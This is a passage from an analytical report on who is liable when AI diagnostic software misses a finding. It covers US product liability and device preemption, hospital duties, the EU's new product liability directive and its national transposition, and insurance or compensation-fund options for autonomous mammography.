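A liability shield for any doctor who followed approved software would increase the pressure to agree with the software, and would leave a patient with no claim against a radiologist who had barely looked at the scan. *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* proposes hospital protocols that protect clinicians who override a flawed recommendation, but these clinicians usually prevent harm and so have little need of protection. Radiologists need it when they examine a flagged scan carefully and dismiss the flag for good reason,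 but turn out to be wrong.

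## The liability of manufacturers and hospitals

A patient with no good claim against the radiologist may still be able to sue the company that made the software or the hospital that installed it. In the brain-bleed case, the patient could argue that the software should have flagged the scan, or that the hospital chose a poor program or set it up badly. If software reports an image on its own, as Vara's September 2026 certificate allows for some mammograms, there may be no radiologist to sue.

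### Claims against the maker in the United States

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause. A patient can bring a design-defect claim, arguing that the product was unsafe even when it worked as intended, or a warning claim, arguing that the manufacturer failed to tell users about a danger.

Diagnostic software may not legally count as a product. American courts have traditionally reserved the word for physical goods and excluded information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, though it suggested that failed software might be treated differently. In 2020 another appeals court held that a program that scored defendants' risk for bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product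 liability claim over a chatbot go ahead to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its replies.

Software that marks a scan conveys information, like the mushroom guide, but companies sell it and the FDA regulates it as a device. A patient can avoid the dispute over whether the software is a product by suing for ordinary negligence, but must then show that the developers were careless.

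In many states, a patient who brings a design claim must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. The obvious alternative is a lower cut-off. In the Danish simulation described earlier, the lower of two cut-offs found four more cancers per 10,000 women and led to 61 more false recalls. A jury that hears only from a woman whose cancer the software missed may consider the lower cut-off safer, but the maker can reply that it would have harmed other women through false recalls.

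The patient could instead show that a competitor's program flags the same image. That is better evidence, but the competitor's program may miss cancers that this one finds. If the maker's own next version catches the tumour, the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bar the patient from using an improvement made after the injury to prove that the earlier version was defective.

Failure-to-warn claims are subject to the learned intermediary rule, under which the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient. The rule makes sense when a radiologist reads the image, because a radiologist who is warned that the software misses small bleeds can look harder for them, while a patient can do nothing with that warning. The rule protects only makers whose warnings are adequate, so it would not help a company that knew its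 software did worse on a new type of scanner and did not tell doctors.

The patient must also prove that a better warning would have changed what the radiologist did. The experiments on automation bias help the manufacturer on this point, because the radiologists in Bernstein's study followed wrong results even though they knew the supposed AI's accuracy. But the same experiments could support a design claim, since they show that manufacturers can foresee over-reliance.

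### How the route to market affects a lawsuit

A 1976 federal law stops states from imposing requirements on a medical device that differ from federal ones or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a New York man sued the manufacturer of a heart catheter that had burst during a procedure and injured him. The catheter had premarket approval, and Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits Lawsuits Against Medical Device Manufacturers* reports that the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the federal law blocked his lawsuit.

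Justice Scalia's (2008) opinion for the court sets a two-part test. Federal law bars a claim if the FDA has set requirements for that particular device and the claim would impose different or additional ones. Premarket approval meets the first condition, because the maker may not significantly change the approved design or label without the FDA's permission. A verdict that the catheter needed a safer design would have met the second by adding a requirement. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements and state law imposes the same duty. Justice Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, argued that Congress passed the 1976 law to protect patients and did not mean to take away their right to sue.

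The court had decided differently in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which concerned a faulty pacemaker. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *Riegel v. Medtronic may leave no remedy for patients*, the pacemaker had reached the market through 510(k), and the court let the design claims proceed. The FDA had found the pacemaker equivalent to an older device but had not required a particular design.

No court appears to have applied these rulings to detection software (CADe), so its legal position has to be inferred from cases about other devices. ImageChecker had premarket approval, which would have barred most claims over its design and warnings. Moving CADe to class II in 2020 probably did not remove that protection from products still in their approved form.

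The best evidence for this comes from two cases that Bexis (2010) reviewed on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies. In one, an MRI scanner's magnet pulled in an oxygen tank, which killed a patient in 2001. The FDA had given the scanner premarket approval in 1985 and moved such scanners to class II in 1988. The court held that the original approval process still protected the manufacturer. Another court said the same about bone cement sold after the FDA moved it to class II, noting that the product had not changed.

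That reasoning may not protect an old CADe product that now runs a new algorithm cleared through 510(k). SCOTUSblog's *More On The Decision in Riegel v. Medtronic* describes the ruling as covering a device "marketed in a form that has received pre-market approval". Bexis had found no case about a device that was modified after its move to class II and then injured someone.

CADe products that have only had 510(k) clearance fall under *Lohr*, so federal law should not preempt most claims against their makers. The makers could argue that the FDA's special controls are also federal requirements with preemptive force. Tauber (2024), writing on the same blog, reports that a federal judge in Louisiana accepted this argument for a glucose monitor classified through De Novo, but let the patient revise the warning claim. A Utah court ruled similarly in 2019 on a device with 510(k) clearance. Tauber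 welcomes these decisions but acknowledges that the overwhelming majority of lower courts read *Lohr* as allowing claims over class II devices.

The argument also looks weaker for CADe than for the glucose monitor. The monitor had to meet specified performance requirements, whereas the CADe rules require evidence that readers perform better with the device but set no minimum improvement. The CADe rules are more specific about labels, so the argument is stronger against warning claims than against design claims.

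| Software | Route to market | Likely position of design and warning claims |
|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker as originally approved | Premarket approval | Mostly barred, even after the 2020 change |
| An older CADe product with a new algorithm | Premarket approval, then 510(k) | Probably open for harm that the new algorithm causes |
| A new CADe product | 510(k) | Open in most courts |
| QuantX, ContaCT or OsteoDetect | De Novo | Open in most courts, but the Louisiana ruling favours the makers |

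The last row is particularly uncertain. *A de novo Look at the FDA's de novo Classification Process* (Ringel and Kenneally, 2023) found little case law on whether De Novo classification protects manufacturers, and a single trial court's decision does not settle the question.

The regulatory route would matter even more for autonomous mammography software in the United States. If the FDA gave the software premarket approval, *Riegel* would bar most claims against the maker, and there would be no radiologist to sue instead. If it came through De Novo classification, patients could probably bring more claims. The learned intermediary rule would also be harder to justify, because no doctor would read the image with the maker's warning in mind.

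### What a hospital can be liable for

Hospitals are generally responsible for their employees' negligence. Many American radiologists work for independent practices, but a hospital may still be liable for their negligence if patients reasonably believe the radiologists are hospital staff. Courts in some states, including Pennsylvania, also hold hospitals directly responsible for providing adequate equipment, choosing competent staff and adopting policies that keep patients safe.

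Choosing software is part of providing equipment. A hospital that buys a program authorised only for adults and runs it on children's scans would have little defence if the program missed a fracture. How much a hospital should test software before use is less clear, since no settled standard specifies how many local images to check. But Google's system needed a new cut-off before it could work properly at 12 English sites, so relying entirely on the maker's figures is risky. A hospital also takes on responsibility when it configures the software, for example by raising the cut-off to reduce alerts.

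Monitoring can both prevent claims and create evidence for them. If a hospital's records show that alerts halved after a scanner upgrade and nobody investigated, a patient could use those records in court. Keeping no records would not necessarily protect the hospital, because the patient could argue that failing to monitor was itself negligent.

The hospital's contract with the supplier affects who finally bears the loss. It may cap the supplier's liability, make the hospital responsible for checking every result, or require the hospital to reimburse the supplier for patients' claims. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for software under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If a patient wins $2 million from the hospital because of a fault in the software, the hospital can recover only $100,000 from the supplier. With a reimbursement clause, the hospital could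 have to pay even if the patient sued only the supplier.

The contract with the supplier doesn't reduce the patient's claim, because the patient hasn't signed it. But it can leave the supplier with little financial reason to fix the software, even though the supplier is best placed to do so. Large hospital groups may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small practice usually has to accept the supplier's.

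### The EU's new product liability rules

European law is about to become more favourable to patients who sue software makers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. The new directive treats software as a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. Patients must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A hospital that develops software for its own use can also count as a manufacturer.

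The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) made this start date one day earlier than in the original text. Products supplied before then stay under the 1985 directive, which left unclear how it applied to software.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. A radiologist who searches an image less carefully when the AI has not marked it could be a similar case. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a label telling radiologists to read every image fully would protect the manufacturer less than it would in the United States.

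Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. The directive gives the example of a smoke alarm. Cancer-detection software arguably belongs in the same category, but a missed cancer doesn't show a fault as plainly as a smoke alarm that fails to sound in a house fire, because every mammography program misses some cancers.

Patients rarely have the technical evidence to prove a defect. Once a patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. For a missed cancer, this might include the mammogram's score and the software's record on similar tumours. The court can also presume part of the patient's case:

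| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The company withholds the mammogram's score |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The company released an update without legally required tests |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | A defect | The software reported a blank image as normal |
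| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of the defect | A causal link | The software overlooked one type of tumour, and a woman with that type got a late diagnosis |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Nobody can explain why a visible tumour got a low score |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The last presumption helps patients most in cases involving AI, because they do not have to explain how the system works. The second also applies when a product lacks logging functions required by law, but the AI Act's logging rules will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

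As long as makers control the software, they remain liable for defects that their updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. They are also liable for harmful behaviour that a program learns after sale. A substantial modification can legally make the software a new product, which restarts the ten-year limit on claims and would probably bring a program sold before 9 December under the new rules. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the previous one was defective.

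Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany and several other countries chose to keep this defence, while Finland's draft law omits it. The defence would be weak if an ordinary test on a clinic's own images could have revealed the defect.

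### National laws and the withdrawn AI directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve more had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

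The delays matter because a patient generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company. Patients in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive where they can. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, although the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

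The directive does not cover a clinic that merely uses software carelessly. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with fault-based claims by letting courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under some conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission would consider a revised proposal or another approach. For now, national law governs claims against clinics.

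### A missed cancer that no radiologist could have caught

Suppose a 58-year-old woman attends screening in 2028 in an EU country that has adopted both the new directive and autonomous reading. The software clears her mammogram, and no radiologist looks at it. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and doctors diagnose a cancer that has spread to her lymph nodes. When they review the mammogram, they can see the tumour.

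Her best claim is probably against the maker, but one missed cancer does not prove a defect. The maker would argue that every way of reading mammograms misses some cancers and that its software performed as well overall as its certificate required. She would argue that women are entitled to expect the software to be at least as safe as the double reading it replaced. The directive does not specify whether the court should compare average performance or ask what radiologists would have done with her image. The choice could decide the case, because software that finds more cancers overall can still miss one that most radiologists would see.

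Her doctors' view of the old mammogram is weak evidence, because they knew where to look. A fairer test would mix it with other mammograms and show them all to radiologists who knew nothing about the case. If eight out of ten wanted to recall her, she would have a strong argument that the software was less safe than the reading it replaced. If only two did, the maker could reasonably reply that most radiologists would not have recalled her either.

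If she proved a defect, the court could presume that it caused the harm, since a late diagnosis is the typical result of a missed cancer. The maker could rebut that presumption by showing that the cancer had already spread when she was screened. It could not reduce what it owed her by blaming the clinic for poor monitoring, though it might later recover some of the money from the clinic under national law. If the maker was outside the EU, she could also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

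If she won, her case might help other women, because the directive lets a court treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. All copies of a software version are alike, although the maker could argue that they fail only on certain kinds of image.

She would usually have to prove fault to succeed against the clinic. She might show that staff ignored an alarm from the monitoring system, or that she had reported symptoms and the software was certified only for women without symptoms. The claim would probably fail if the clinic had followed every instruction. If the clinic had substantially modified the software without the maker's consent, the directive could treat it as the manufacturer. Her claim would be easier in Germany under today's rules, because they require two doctors to read every mammogram.

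A claim against the screening programme is harder to win if it challenges the decision to permit autonomous reading, since courts tend to leave such policy choices to public authorities. A patient would have a stronger claim if she could show that the programme knew of a fault and did nothing, or that it had not told women that software alone might read their mammograms.

Screening programmes cannot rely on the argument that screening is imperfect. In 1999 the English Court of Appeal upheld findings of negligence against a health authority whose staff had reported abnormal cervical smears as negative. The experts agreed that staff should report a smear as negative only if they had absolute confidence that it was. A court that held autonomous software to this standard would need to examine the cut-off below which the software cleared mammograms.

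### Making the maker pay or insure

The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance for them. The company behind IDx-DR, the retinal-image program, has said it does both.

The case for such a rule is stronger for autonomous software than for software whose marks a radiologist reviews. The maker designs the product and controls its updates, and in Vara's system the maker's monitoring software sets each site's cut-off. Patients also wouldn't have to work out which of several organisations made the mistake. But insurance only ensures there is money to pay claims, and someone still has to decide which missed cancers deserve compensation.

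The cost of cover could be large compared with the labour saved. The expected payout for each mammogram that the software clears is

$$\text{payout} = m \times s \times A$$

where *m* is the share of cleared mammograms with a cancer that radiologists would have found, *s* is the share of those misses that lead to a successful claim, and *A* is the average award. In PRAIM, radiologists working without software found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 mammograms that it would have tagged normal. If one such miss in ten led to an award of £200,000, the payout would be £4.60 per cleared mammogram. At one in fifty, it would be 92p. Guerriero and colleagues' 2011 figures for England imply that dropping one reader saved about £1.18 per woman, so dropping two would have saved about £2.35.

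The claim rates and the award are guesses, and radiologists' pay has risen since 2011. But insuring autonomous reading could plausibly cost more than the radiologists' readings it replaced. That would be a reason for caution about autonomous reading, not about insurance, because without compensation the women whose cancers were missed would bear the losses.

Insurers would also face an unusual risk, because a faulty update can affect every site in the same week and lead to hundreds of claims, whereas radiologists make their mistakes at different times. EU device law already requires manufacturers to arrange financial cover in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size. A small company that clears mammograms for a whole country may therefore need far more cover than its size suggests.

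Putting all the liability on the manufacturer would give clinics less reason to watch for faults. A better arrangement would make the manufacturer compensate the patient and let it recover money from a clinic that had ignored an alarm. The directive allows this if national law does.

Another possibility is a compensation fund. Sweden's patient insurance already pays for some avoidable injuries without proof of negligence, and the directive does not prevent such schemes. A levy on each mammogram the software clears could pay for a similar fund for autonomous screening, so women would not have to prove a defect in court. The fund would still have to separate avoidable misses from cancers that no reader could have seen, perhaps by showing the mammograms to a panel of radiologists who did not know the outcome.
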